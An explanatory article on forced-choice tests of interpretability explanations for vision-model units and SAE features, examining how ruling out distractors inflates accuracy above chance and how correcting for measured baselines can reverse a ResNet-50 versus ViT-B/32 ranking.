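# Chance baselines and distractor shortcuts in forced-choice tests of interpretability

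## How a forced-choice test of an explanation works

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of it consists of claims about what particular parts of a network respond to, such as dog snouts or verbs of returning. Researchers support such a claim with an explanation, which might be a set of pictures or a sentence, and they commonly test the explanation with multiple-choice questions. A person or a language model studies the explanation and picks the option that fits it, and the score is the share of correct picks. A weakness of this method is that test-takers can pick the correct option for reasons unrelated to the knowledge the question is meant to test.

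### Units, features and explanations

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers. A unit is one place in such a list, either a single neuron or, in many image networks, a channel. Its activation is the number in that place for a given input, or for a given position in the input, such as a patch of an image or a word or piece of a word in a text. A unit responds strongly when its activation is high.

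Units would be the obvious things to explain, except that many of them respond to several unrelated things at once. Researchers call such units polysemantic. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe as a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input while using only a few of its hidden neurons at a time. The input here is x, the list of activations that the large network produces at one position. The SAE rewrites it as a sum:

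x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction the SAE has learned, each a measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. The dictionary of directions is large, but nearly all the a's are zero for any one input. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained SAEs on image models with dictionaries of 3,840 or 7,680 directions and let only 38 of them be active at once.

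A feature is a direction in the activations that researchers treat as one candidate concept. It can be an entry in an SAE's dictionary or an individual unit. It is only a candidate because training an SAE does not guarantee that a direction stands for anything a person could name.

An explanation is whatever a researcher shows to convey what a feature responds to. For image models, it is often a set of photographs that activate the feature very strongly. It can also be a synthetic image, made by a program that adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the activation, or a heatmap that marks where in a photograph the feature is active. Colin and colleagues gave their participants all three together. For language models, the explanation is usually a sentence written by another language model. Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B forty snippets of text in which a feature was active, with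 the activating words emphasised, and asked for a description. One feature was active on snippets such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

### One trial, piece by piece

The best-known test for image models comes from Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In its standard form, a participant sees reference images, which serve as the explanation, on both sides of a screen. Those on one side activate a feature very strongly, and those on the other activate it least. In the middle are two new photographs, the queries. One activates the feature strongly and is the target, while the other does not and is the distractor. The participant picks the photograph they think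 is the target by clicking a number beside it from 1 to 3, where 3 means "very confident". The screen then shows the right answer before the next trial begins.

In a forced-choice trial, the judge (the person or model that answers) must pick one of a fixed set of answers, with no option for "I can't tell". A judge who has no idea therefore still gets some trials right by guessing.

The score is the proportion of correct answers. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) call this proportion a unit's interpretability score. They collected more than 130,000 responses to compute it for nine image models. The score does not include the confidence rating, so a lucky guess counts as much as a correct answer based on understanding the feature.

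Borowski and colleagues took the queries from the extreme ends of the activation range because they wanted participants to do as well as possible, so the participants' accuracies (92% with natural reference images, 82% with synthetic ones) are closer to an upper bound than to a typical value. Queries so far apart in activation may well look very different from each other.

### Other formats

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of single decisions rather than of features. Participants saw a photograph, often of a bird, and four classes that an image classifier might have assigned to it, each with a heatmap or other explanation. In one task they picked the class the model had predicted, and in another they picked the correct class. The screens left out the class names so that knowing about birds would not help.

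Intruder tests instead ask which example does not belong. The idea comes from work on topic models, programs that sort the words of a large collection of texts into themes. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, used six words per question, five from one topic and one from elsewhere. In "painting, paintings, casualties, painter, literary, poems", the intruder, "casualties", is easy to spot. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted this to SAE features with five snippets of text, four that activate the feature and one that does not. This format uses the four activating snippets in place of a written description of the feature.

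Yes/no tests are the easiest to automate. Paulo and colleagues reason that a good description should work as a classifier, separating texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. So a language model receives the description and a batch of texts, and judges whether each text activates the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes a prompt for this test that tells the model to return only a list of ones and zeros.

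Plain accuracy is a poor score for such verdicts, because the two kinds of item seldom come in equal numbers. On Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes a stored test with twenty activating examples and five non-activating ones. A judge that answers "yes" every time gets 80% of those right. Chen therefore uses balanced accuracy:

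balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positive items answered "yes" + share of negative items answered "no")

The judge that always answers "yes" now scores ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5. A judge that answers "yes" at random with probability q also scores 0.5, since ½ × (q + 1 − q) = ½ for any q. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports a different score, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly drawn positive item gets a higher rating than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. The chance level for AUC is also 0.5.

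With k options and one right answer, uniform random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/k. This accuracy, called nominal chance, depends only on the test's format.

| Format | Options | Nominal chance | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two images activates the feature | 2 | 0.5 | Borowski and colleagues; Zimmermann and colleagues |
| Choose the model's prediction from four | 4 | 0.25 | Kim and colleagues |
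| Find the one intruder among five examples | 5 | 0.20 | Paulo and Belrose |
| Answer yes or no for each text | 2 | 0.5 (balanced accuracy) | Paulo and colleagues; Chen |

### Why researchers wanted tests that people can fail

Asking people how clear they find an explanation is simpler than running a forced-choice test, and researchers have often done something like this or just printed a few striking pictures. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that this reliance on intuition had misled the field. They blamed the appeal of visualisations, weak checking of the principles behind the methods, a lack of quantification and a shortage of studies with actual users. They proposed that researchers state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that a claim about a model's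 internals can be corrected only if evidence could in principle disprove it.

A rating of clarity is hard to disprove because it reports only the participant's impression. She can find a heatmap convincing without knowing whether it told her anything true. When Kim and colleagues showed people one prediction at a time with its explanation, the participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. With GradCAM, a popular heatmap method, on bird photographs, they accepted correct predictions only slightly more often than incorrect ones (72.4% versus 67.2%). Participants' average rating of their own understanding also fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they saw their scores.

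Comparisons between models have the same problem. Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features in their own words and to rate their confidence. Of the six image models in the study, DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings, but independent descriptions of its features agreed with each other the least. Hoyle and colleagues found a related problem with topic models, where one model did better on coherence ratings and another did better on the intruder task. Their result doesn't show which measure was right, but it does mean that a researcher's choice between the two partly determines which model comes out ahead.

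The forced-choice test was an improvement because the judge's answer is right or wrong regardless of how the judge feels about it. An explanation that conveys nothing should leave the score at chance, but it may not.

### Chance, baselines and shortcuts

Suppose a colleague asks you to collect her aunt from the station and gives you a note describing the aunt. Two people are standing on the platform, and the one you approach is the aunt. Does that show the note was good?

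Nominal chance was one half, so a single success proves little. Even a hundred successes at a hundred stations would not show that you had understood the note, because you could have found the aunt in other ways. If the other person wore a guard's uniform, you could have used elimination, which means choosing the target by ruling out the distractors. You might also have chosen the person who was looking around for a lift, a cue that comes from the situation rather than the note. Or you might have seen the aunt's photograph on your colleague's desk. Each of these is a shortcut, a way of answering correctly without understanding the explanation.

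We can measure what the note contributed by sending other people to the same platforms with a worse one. Their note could be blank, or it could read "she is a person of ordinary height". Such a note is a low-information input, a replacement for the explanation that contains little or no information about the thing in question. The share of aunts these people bring home is the measured baseline. If it is 75%, and people with the real note bring home 80%, then the note added about five points, and most of the improvement over the nominal 50% came from other clues, such as guards' uniforms.

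Nominal chance can be calculated from the number of options, but a measured baseline requires an experiment, and its value depends on the items and judges used. This extra work probably explains why many studies report only nominal chance.

### What a significance test establishes

Studies of this kind often report that accuracy was "significantly above chance". Take a judge who answers n trials with two options each and guesses every time. The probability of getting at least c of them right is

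P(X ≥ c) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.5ᵏ × 0.5ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from c to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. For a format with another nominal chance p, the factors become pᵏ and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This is the binomial test. If the probability comes out small, by convention below 0.05, the researcher rejects the idea that the judge was guessing.

Whether 60% accuracy can be distinguished from guessing depends heavily on the number of trials. A guesser scores 60% or higher with probability 0.25 in 20 trials, 0.028 in 100 trials, and less than one in a billion in 1,000 trials. With 10,000 trials, even 52% accuracy is four standard errors above chance, so statistical significance is a poor measure of effect size.

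The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. They usually are not, since one attentive participant may answer forty of them. Kim and colleagues handled this by computing each participant's accuracy and comparing those accuracies with chance in a t-test, so that the unit of analysis is the participant.

Passing the test rules out only the hypothesis that the judge picks at random among the options. It doesn't show what the judge does instead. In a test with two options, a judge who understands none of the explanations but can rule out the distractor in one trial out of five, and guesses in the rest, has an expected accuracy of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Over a thousand trials, she would pass about as easily as someone who had learned something from the explanations. Ruling out one distractor reveals the answer when there are two options, but with four it only raises the chance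 of guessing correctly from 1/4 to 1/3.

Colin and colleagues ran two-image trials for one model in which they replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones that carried little or no information about the feature. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials, which is about ten standard errors above one half on a binomial test. They were plainly not guessing, and the strongly activating images could not have helped them because those images had been removed.

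Kim and colleagues kept nominal chance as their baseline because they had hidden the class names, so without the explanations participants would have had nothing relevant to choose by. That seems right for a baseline with no explanation, but it doesn't account for a participant who simply picks the tidiest of the four heatmaps. The study's results show signs of something like this. With GradCAM on birds, participants found the correct class in 71.2% of trials when the model had been right and in 26.4% when it had been wrong, barely above the nominal 25%. Kim and colleagues suggest that explanations of correct predictions may look more coherent and convincing.

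When Borowski and colleagues went through their trials feature by feature, they were often surprised that participants had found the correct image, and wrote that the reasons were "unclear to us".

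## Ruling out the wrong image in the two-image test

One possible reason is that participants recognised the distractor rather than the target. The distractor comes from the same end of the activation range as the minimally activating reference images, so a participant who notices that one query image belongs with them can click on the other without knowing what the feature responds to. In conversations after the experiment, three participants emphasised to Borowski and colleagues that the minimally activating images had played an important role in their decisions.

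In a second experiment, with 23 participants, Borowski and colleagues varied whether the screen showed minimally activating images and whether it showed one image of each kind or nine. Participants tended to do better when they had more images, and also when they had the minimally activating ones. Accuracy was 73% with a single maximally activating photograph as the only reference, and 91% with nine photographs of each kind.

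Elimination would produce this pattern, but so could a better understanding of the feature. Seeing what a feature doesn't respond to may help a person understand what it does respond to, and Borowski and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that negative examples help people grasp what a dataset contains. Both explanations predict correct answers, so we can't distinguish them from accuracy alone.

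### The test at scale

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the version with nine reference images of each kind on nine image classifiers. The smallest was GoogLeNet, a network from almost a decade earlier with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others included ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them together. Some networks were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images collected from the web. The study covered 767 units, or roughly 85 per network. The researchers chose each unit by picking a layer at random and then a random unit within it, because convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers and a plain random draw would have favoured those.

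The participants were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each did at least five practice trials and then 40 real ones, with five very easy trials mixed in to catch people who weren't paying attention. As in the original test, they saw the right answer after every trial. Nobody saw the same unit twice, and thirty people answered for each unit. Of the 133,310 responses, about 76,000 passed the quality checks, which excluded, for example, anyone who picked the same screen position in more than 90% of trials.

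With natural photographs as references, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues had decided in advance that a gap of ten percentage points between two models would matter in practice. They concluded that larger models and larger datasets do not make individual units easier to understand.

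Their method of choosing images makes elimination easier. For each unit they prepared 20 trials, using the 180 most extreme images at each end of the activation range as references and the next 20 as queries. The ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so the distractor ranks very close to the minimally activating references. If those references have something visible in common, the distractor will probably have it too.

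The instructions also allowed participants to answer by ruling out the wrong image. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted people to be able to do the task without knowing anything about neural networks, so they asked which set of reference images fitted a query better. This makes each trial a task of sorting two query images between two reference sets, so a participant who can place either image can place the other by elimination.

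### Less extreme queries

Zimmermann and colleagues suspected that the extreme queries made the test too easy, so they repeated it with less extreme ones for ResNet-50 and for a ResNet-50 trained on the larger web dataset. They kept the same reference images. The strongly activating query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations in the medium version, the 95th in the hard version and the 85th in the very hard version. The weakly activating query was also less extreme.

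Accuracy fell sharply even in the medium version. With synthetic reference images, it was already fairly low and dropped almost to chance, and the researchers did not test that condition further. With natural photographs, it kept falling for nearly every unit as the queries became less extreme. The size of a unit's drop had little to do with its score in the easy version, so a unit that seemed perfectly clear with the most extreme queries could be baffling with slightly less extreme ones.

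The harder versions could be unfair if a unit's strongest activations came from one cluster of images, such as dog snouts, and its moderately strong ones came from another. References drawn from the snouts would then not help a participant judge the queries. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no sign of separate clusters. They took the drop in performance as evidence that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is quite limited.

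Elimination could also explain at least part of the drop. About 12,800 ImageNet photographs activate the unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile, whereas the targets in the easy version rank among the top 200. At the bottom of the range, the distractor in the easy version ranks right beside the minimally activating references. In the harder versions, thousands of photographs rank between them, and the distractor may no longer share whatever made the references recognisable. The harder versions therefore make it harder both to match the target and to rule out the distractor, so we can't tell from the drop which method participants had been using.

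Changing only one of the queries would show which image participants relied on. If accuracy stayed high with an ordinary target and an extreme distractor, but fell sharply with an extreme target and an ordinary distractor, participants must have been relying mainly on the distractor.

### The corn trial and the control

Colin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a trial from the study by Zimmermann and colleagues. The minimally activating references make it obvious that the unit is, in their words, "not a corn detector". A participant can therefore answer correctly by ruling out the query that matches the corn. The nine maximally activating references are hard to describe, but the participant does not need to see what they have in common.

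In a sense, this participant has understood something about the unit. She has correctly learned that its activation is very low for corn, which would help her predict its activation for other pictures of corn. If a researcher only wants to claim that people can tell a unit's strongest inputs from its weakest, her answer is legitimate evidence. But researchers usually want to claim that people know what the unit responds to. She doesn't know that, so she would have to guess if she were shown two new photographs without corn.

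The control with low-information reference images measures how often this happens. Colin and colleagues kept the minimally activating references and replaced the maximally activating ones with images ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000 by the unit's activation. If the test measured only understanding of the feature, participants would score 50% with these references.

They did better than that for both of the networks that Colin and colleagues tried.

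| Network | Trials | Participants | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,480 | 62 | 60.0% | 58.1% to 62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1,840 | 46 | 53.6% | 51.3% to 55.9% |

The ViT-B/32 result is about three standard errors above one half, much closer to chance than the ResNet-50 result. The 6.4-point gap between them may matter more than either result, because Colin and colleagues argue that it changes which network looks more interpretable.

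Their appendix on the control shows the corn trial in its original and altered forms. It omits the units they used, how they recruited these participants, and the participants' accuracy on unaltered trials. Without that accuracy, the scores from the altered trials can only be compared with scores that Zimmermann and colleagues collected from different people, and a difference between the two groups would look just like an effect of the images.

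### A simple model of elimination

We can put the argument into a small model. Suppose that in any trial the judge understands the feature with probability u, in which case she answers correctly. If she doesn't understand it, she manages to rule out the distractor with probability e, and again answers correctly. If that fails too, she guesses, and is right half the time. Her expected accuracy A is

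A = u + (1 − u) × [e + (1 − e)/2] = u + (1 − u)(1 + e)/2

We can't determine both u and e from a single score. An accuracy of 80% fits a judge who understands the feature in 60% of trials and never eliminates anything (u = 0.6, e = 0), one who understands it in half of the trials and sometimes eliminates the wrong image (u = 0.5, e = 0.2), and even one who never understands a feature (u = 0, e = 0.6).

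The control supplies the missing measurement. If the mid-ranked images make understanding impossible, then u = 0 and the measured baseline B is

B = (1 + e)/2, so e = 2B − 1

For ResNet-50 this gives e = 2 × 0.600 − 1 = 0.20, and for ViT-B/32 it gives e = 2 × 0.536 − 1 = 0.07. Participants could therefore rule out the distractor in about one trial in five for ResNet-50 and one in fourteen for ViT-B/32. The confidence intervals for e, which are twice as wide as those for accuracy, are 0.16 to 0.24 for ResNet-50 and 0.03 to 0.12 for ViT-B/32.

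Ruling out a distractor helps less in tests with more options. If there are k options and the judge can rule out j distractors, she guesses among the other k − j and is right with probability 1/(k − j). With five options, a judge who has ruled out three distractors still has only a one-half chance of being right.

Usually j will vary from trial to trial. Suppose the judge can rule out each distractor with probability r, independently of the others. Averaging 1/(k − j) over all the possible values of j gives a tidy result:

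expected accuracy without understanding = (1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ⁻¹)/k

For k = 2 this is (1 + r)/2, the same as the baseline in the two-image model.

| Options | Nominal chance | Accuracy if r = 0.2 | Accuracy if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 25% | 31% | 54% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 46% |

The same skill at elimination that adds ten points to a two-option test adds only five to a five-option test, but the gain is this small only if the distractors differ from each other. If all four distractors were pictures of corn, the judge could rule them all out together. If she did so with probability 0.2, her expected accuracy would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%, compared with 25% if she had to rule out each one separately.

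### How far to trust the estimates

The model assumes that the mid-ranked images carry no information, which might be slightly wrong. The difficulty experiment gives some support for this assumption, since participants struggled to connect the strongest images even with ones from the 99th percentile, let alone the 50th. But some units respond to properties that vary by degree, such as brightness. A brightness unit's minimally activating images would be nearly black and its mid-ranked ones grey, so a participant who compared the two sets could work out that brighter images activate the unit more. She would then pick the brighter query because she understood the unit, but her answer would be classed as elimination under the model.

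On the other hand, the mid-ranked images could make elimination look rarer than it is. Participants who expect the images on that side of the screen to show the feature may spend their effort searching for a pattern that doesn't exist. They will sometimes think they have found one, and sometimes it will lead them to choose the distractor. The model doesn't account for participants being misled, so it would count these trials as failures to eliminate.

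Feedback could also inflate accuracy on the altered trials. In the design of Zimmermann and colleagues, participants never see the same unit twice, so feedback can't teach them about a particular unit, but it can teach them a strategy. If the altered trials also came with feedback, participants could have learned after a few of them that only one set of references was worth studying, and so become better at elimination than people are in the ordinary test. Plotting accuracy against trial number would show this, since accuracy should rise as participants learn the strategy.

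Participants could have been using the queries alone, since strongly activating photographs might look more striking, for instance. This seems unlikely to explain much, because Borowski and colleagues found that participants who saw no reference images were close to chance. They tested GoogLeNet with other participants, though, so their result isn't proof for ResNet-50.

The confidence intervals need more caution than the averages. Their widths ignore the fact that each participant answered 40 trials. If two answers from the same participant have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall accuracy grows by a factor of

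1 + (40 − 1)ρ

For ViT-B/32, a correlation of only 0.04 would widen the interval enough to include 50%. For ResNet-50, the correlation would have to be about 0.66, which is implausibly high for this sort of task. Differences between participants could therefore easily account for the ViT-B/32 baseline, but not the ResNet-50 one.

Differences between units are probably a bigger problem. Elimination depends on the images, and if a unit's weakest images are all of corn, participants can repeatedly rule out its distractors. In the extreme case, participants could always eliminate the distractor for one ResNet-50 unit in five and never for the others, which would also produce an accuracy of 60%. Precision would then depend on the number of units, and having thousands of trials would help much less than it seems to. With 84 units per network, the interval for ResNet-50 would run from about 55%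 to 65%, and the one for ViT-B/32 from about 50% to 57%. The gap between the two networks would shrink from about four standard errors to about two. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but even a milder version would leave the difference between the networks less certain than the elimination effect in ResNet-50.

Using one value of e for all units is also a problem. The control measures how often participants can eliminate across all trials, but the model requires the rate for trials they don't understand. These rates will differ if the units that are easy to understand are also the ones where elimination is easy. Suppose half of a network's units are clear and half are murky. Participants understand all the clear ones in the ordinary test, and in the control they can eliminate in 40% of trials with clear units but never with murky ones. The control would give e = 0.2. With u = 0.5,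 the model would predict an ordinary score of 80%, but the true score would be 75%, because participants can eliminate only in trials they already understand. If elimination worked best for murky units, the model would instead predict too low a score. Running both versions of the trial on the same units would show which is the case.

### Why the baseline might depend on the network

The trials have the same layout for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, so a real difference in baselines must come from the images at the bottom of each network's range or from who happened to take part.

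Whether participants can rule out the wrong image may depend on the kind of layer. Zimmermann and colleagues took units in convolutional networks from convolution layers, normalisation layers and the outputs of larger blocks, but took units in vision transformers only from feedforward layers. The output of a convolution can be strongly negative. When it is, the minimally activating photographs are ones that push the unit's activation down, and they can have as much in common as the ones that push it up. But many networks also contain functions that turn every negative number into zero. After such a function, thousands of photographs may share the lowest activation, and nine picked from among them could show nine unrelated things. Participants would then have no basis for ruling out an image.

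A network with more units of the strongly negative kind would therefore have a higher baseline, even if its units were no easier to understand. This is a conjecture about ResNet-50, since Colin and colleagues measured the gap but did not trace its cause. A researcher could easily test it by measuring how similar each unit's minimally activating images are to each other and checking whether that similarity predicts accuracy in the control.

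The mix of early and late layers could have a similar effect. Units in early layers often respond to colours and stripes, and units in late layers to objects and their parts. If an early unit's least activating images are all plain blue, for example, most people will immediately spot a blue distractor. A late unit's least activating images might share something just as obvious, as the corn did, or something that only a specialist, such as a botanist, would notice.

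### Automated judges

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the participants with programs that measure how similar two images look. Such a program's formula shows exactly which references it uses, so we can check whether it uses elimination.

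Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, built a judge that ignores the minimally activating images. It compares each query x with the nine maximally activating images x₁ to x₉ and keeps the highest similarity:

sim(x, references) = max over k = 1, …, 9 of sim(x, xₖ)

The judge then chooses the query with the higher value. Klindt and colleagues compared images using LPIPS, which passes both images through an image-recognition network and compares the resulting patterns of activation. In the corn trial, this judge could not count corn against a query. It would have to find the target by its resemblance to the maximally activating images, which are so varied that it might well fail.

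Klindt and colleagues checked the judge against the choices people made in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues. Agreement was moderate for the early layers of ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (chance is 0.5), and worse for later layers. The judge's accuracy was also often at its maximum, which made it useless for telling units apart. For their main results, Klindt and colleagues used a simpler index, the average similarity between a unit's five most activating images. This index also leaves out the minimally activating images, and it involves no multiple-choice question, so there is no wrong image to rule out.

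The following year, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced a different judge, which does use both sets of references. Call the target q⁺ and the distractor q⁻, and call the maximally and minimally activating references E⁺ and E⁻. The program computes s(q, E), the average similarity between a query and a set of references, using a measure called DreamSim that its developers had tuned to match human judgements of similarity. For each query it then works out how much closer the query is to E⁺ than to E⁻:

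Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

The probability of a correct choice is σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)). The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with zero mapped to 0.5, and the constant α sets how confident the judge is. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of this probability over 20 trials.

Rearranging the difference makes the role of elimination visible:

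Δ₊ − Δ₋ = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The left-hand bracketed expression is large when the target looks more like the maximally activating images than the distractor does. The right-hand one is large when the distractor looks more like the minimally activating images than the target does, which is the cue that reveals the answer in the corn trial. The two expressions have equal weight. If we replaced E⁺ with mid-ranked images, as Colin and colleagues did for their human participants, the left-hand expression would be near zero on average, but the right-hand one would not change. The score would therefore still tend to be above 0.5 whenever the distractor resembled the minimally activating images more than the target did.

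So elimination is built into this score. That was a reasonable choice, because the score was meant to predict how people would do on a test in which they could see both sets of images. It does this very well. Its correlation with human scores is 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units, where Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate that noise in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. They also picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring previously untested units from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard.

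It is unclear whether the minimally activating images explain the improvement over the judge of Klindt and colleagues, because too much else changed. DreamSim replaced LPIPS, an average replaced a maximum, and the two papers measured agreement differently, one on single choices and the other on averages over many participants. Recomputing the Machine Interpretability Score without the right-hand brackets would settle the question. If the correlation with human scores fell, this would suggest that the participants had been using the minimally activating images too.

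A high correlation with human scores also can't show that a metric measures understanding, because the human scores include whatever participants gained by elimination. Results for the hardest units suggest how large that gain could be. The 42 lowest-scoring units in ResNet-50 had an average Machine Interpretability Score of 0.59, and human accuracies were close to the predicted values. Participants in the ResNet-50 control reached almost the same accuracy, 60.0%, without any informative images of the feature. The match may be a coincidence, because the control probably used different units and the hardest units may not be typical in how easily they allow elimination. Still, an accuracy of 59% on these units would look like weak understanding if compared with the nominal chance of 50%, but not if compared with the measured baseline.

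The same uncertainty affects the larger comparisons that automation makes possible. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models and found that models with better classification performance tended to have less interpretable units. If the minimally activating images are more recognisable in some architectures than in others, part of the variation between those models reflects how easy it is to rule out the distractor. With a program as the judge, running the mid-ranked control on all 835 models would take only computing time.

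## What correcting for the baseline does to a ranking

The two measured baselines are 6.4 points apart, a bigger gap than the one between the two networks' scores in the ordinary test. Colin and colleagues quote those scores from Zimmermann and colleagues as 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, so on raw accuracy ResNet-50 looks more interpretable by three points. When Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline from its score, ResNet-50 stands 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 stands 27 points above, and the ranking reverses. They conclude that raw accuracies from this test can't be compared across architectures. (The published percentages give 80 − 53.6 = 26.4 for ViT-B/32, so the 27 probably comes from an unrounded score slightly above 80%.)

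Correcting for the baseline can change a ranking only when the networks' baselines differ. If both networks had the same baseline, any reasonable correction would leave ResNet-50 ahead because its raw score is higher. Nominal chance is 50% for every network in a two-image test, so correcting for it never changes the order. When the baselines differ, we have to decide how many points above 60% should count the same as a given number of points above 53.6%, and there is more than one defensible answer.

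### Four corrections

Call the raw accuracy A and the measured baseline B, both written as proportions. The simplest correction is the one that Colin and colleagues used:

subtraction = A − B

Subtracting the baseline B from accuracy treats every percentage point as equal, so going from 54% to 64% counts as much as going from 90% to 100%. It also gives each network a different maximum score, 1 − B. If participants had answered every trial correctly for both networks, ResNet-50 would score 40 points and ViT-B/32 would score 46.4, so ViT-B/32 would rank higher.

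Normalised gain avoids this by dividing by the room above the baseline:

normalised gain = (A − B)/(1 − B)

A perfect score now gives 1 for any network, and a score at the baseline gives 0. This is the classical correction for guessing in exams, with the measured baseline in place of 1/k. Exams often apply the correction through negative marking, which *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) describes as one point for a right answer and a penalty of 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, so that guessing gains nothing on average. If a test-taker answers every question, the average mark is

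A − (1 − A)/(k − 1) = (A − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

The penalty for a wrong answer has to be B/(1 − B) instead if a judge at the measured baseline B is to average zero. In a two-image test, the penalty is one point when the baseline is nominal chance. With the measured baselines, it is 1.5 points for ResNet-50 and about 1.16 for ViT-B/32.

We also get normalised gain if we solve the elimination model for u, the share of trials in which the participant understands the feature. Normalised gain therefore shares that model's assumptions that understanding is all or nothing and that elimination is equally easy in every trial.

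The third correction uses odds. An accuracy of 80% means four right answers for every wrong one, or odds of 4. The correction is

difference in log-odds = ln(A/(1 − A)) − ln(B/(1 − B))

Measuring the gain over baseline in log-odds assumes that a good explanation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor whatever the participant's starting accuracy. Log-odds stretch the scale near 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 68%.

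The last correction comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe decisions based on noisy evidence. Suppose each query image gives the participant an impression of how strongly it activates the unit. These impressions vary randomly, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the target's average is higher than the distractor's by an amount called d′. The participant picks the image with the stronger impression. The difference between two such impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so she is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If z is the inverse of Φ, then

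d′ = √2 × z(A)

difference in d′ = √2 × [z(A) − z(B)]

This correction treats participants as having evidence of some strength, rather than as either understanding or failing to understand. It assumes that the explanation moves the two images apart by a certain distance, which adds to the distance the shortcut already put between them.

Colin and colleagues published only the subtraction, but we can calculate the other corrections from the same four percentages. The table also gives the results with nominal chance as the baseline.

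| Correction | ResNet-50, baseline 50% | ViT-B/32, baseline 50% | ResNet-50, baseline 60.0% | ViT-B/32, baseline 53.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction (points) | 33.0 | 30.0 | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Normalised gain | 0.660 | 0.600 | 0.575 | 0.569 |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.59 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Difference in d′ | 1.35 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.06 |

With the measured baselines, ResNet-50 loses its lead on all four scales. ViT-B/32 moves ahead on three, and the two networks are tied on normalised gain. The 0.006 difference in ResNet-50's favour is within rounding error, because a score published as 83% could be anywhere from 82.5% to 83.5%, which gives a normalised gain between 0.56 and 0.59.

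To tie with ViT-B/32, ResNet-50 would have needed to score 86.4% under subtraction, 84.2% under d′, 83.9% under log-odds and 82.8% under normalised gain. Its published score of 83% is below the first three and roughly equal to the last.

### Why subtraction shows the largest reversal

In the elimination model, A = u + (1 − u)B, which we can rearrange as

A − B = u(1 − B)

So if people understand two networks equally well, subtracting the baseline gives a lower score to the network with the higher baseline. If participants understood the feature in exactly 57% of trials for both networks, subtraction would give 22.8 points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 for ViT-B/32, almost exactly the values in the table. If the model is right, the apparent reversal could therefore occur even if participants understood both networks equally well.

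The two corrections disagree because they measure different things. Subtraction measures how much accuracy participants lose when we take the explanation away. If a participant understands the feature but could also have ruled out the corn, she would have answered correctly without the explanation, so subtraction doesn't count that trial in the explanation's favour. Normalised gain does, because it estimates how often participants understood the feature. A researcher should therefore subtract to find out how much the maximally activating images improved people's scores, and prefer normalised gain, if its assumptions hold, to find out how often people understood the feature.

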